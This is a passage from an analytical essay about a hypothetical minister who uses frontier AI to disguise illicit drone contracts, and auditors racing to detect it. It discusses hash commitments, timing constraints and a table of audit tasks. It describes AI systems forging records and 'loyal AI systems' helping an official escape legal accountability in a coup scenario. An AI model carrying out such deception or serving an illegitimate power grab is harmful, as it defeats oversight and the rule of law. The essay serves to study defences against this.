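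Other differences help the checker. A false contract has to agree with customs records, delivery notes and what the lorry driver remembers. The ministry's AI can make a contract for drones look like one for traffic lights, but an inspector who opens the right crate will see the drones without any help from AI. There are usually several checkers too, and an official who leaks one genuine document can expose a deception that cost millions. So the odds in Hex are a warning about pure contests of reasoning and shouldn't be read as odds for a coup.

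Checkers can also change the contest by making records difficult to alter. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws uses a method that would work for contracts. Before revealing a flaw's details, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the document that describes them. Changing even one letter of the document produces a different code, so anyone can later confirm that the details haven't changed.

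If the law required the ministry to publish a hash of every contract on the day of signing, a laptop would be enough to check whether anyone had changed a contract afterward. Payments without a matching contract would also be easy to spot. The minister could still lie in the original contract, but he would have only that day's AI to help him, while the auditors could examine the contract with every better model that came later.

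### Can the auditors finish in time?

Having years to examine an old contract helps only if the auditors' findings still matter when they get them. A fixed-level check works in time if

lag + approval + follow-up < time until the minister no longer has to obey

Suppose the minister's drones arrive 12 months from now, and after that he can ignore the auditors. The office waits six months for an open model to match today's frontier, takes 18 months to approve it, and spends two months following up the alarms. The table applies these timings to four of the office's tasks, assuming the office has already approved an older model.

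| Task | Does the difficulty stay fixed? | How could the minister adapt? | Months until the office has a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every supplier and payment | Yes | He can't, if the archive is sealed | Less than 1 |
| Match payments to deliveries and company registers | Yes | By forging records outside the ministry too | 2 |
| Find disguises in signed contracts that only today's frontier can see through | Yes | He can't, if the archive is sealed | 26 |
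| Catch new disguises as he writes them | No | By testing each one against the best model he has | Unknown |

The office can do the first two tasks with last year's model and finish long before the drones arrive. To detect new disguises, it needs close to the ministry's strength on each contract, or evidence from a source the minister doesn't control.

Finding the disguises in the signed contracts is also a fixed-level check, but the office would take 26 months and finish 14 months too late. Immediate access to the frontier model would save only six months. Cutting approval from 18 months to two would save 16, bringing the total down to ten, just in time. That would probably cost much less than matching the ministry's compute, though a rushed approval might let through a model that produces too many false alarms or that a court won't accept.

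A result that arrives too late to stop the delivery may still be useful if the courts and the army still follow the law, because the minister could go to prison for it. It is much less useful once he has loyal AI systems in place, for the reasons Davidson gives.

A minister with thousands of copies of an AI doing the planning and paperwork might need only six months instead of twelve, although factories would still have to build the drones. The ten-month route would then be too slow. The office would need both early access to the frontier model and a two-month approval to finish in four months.
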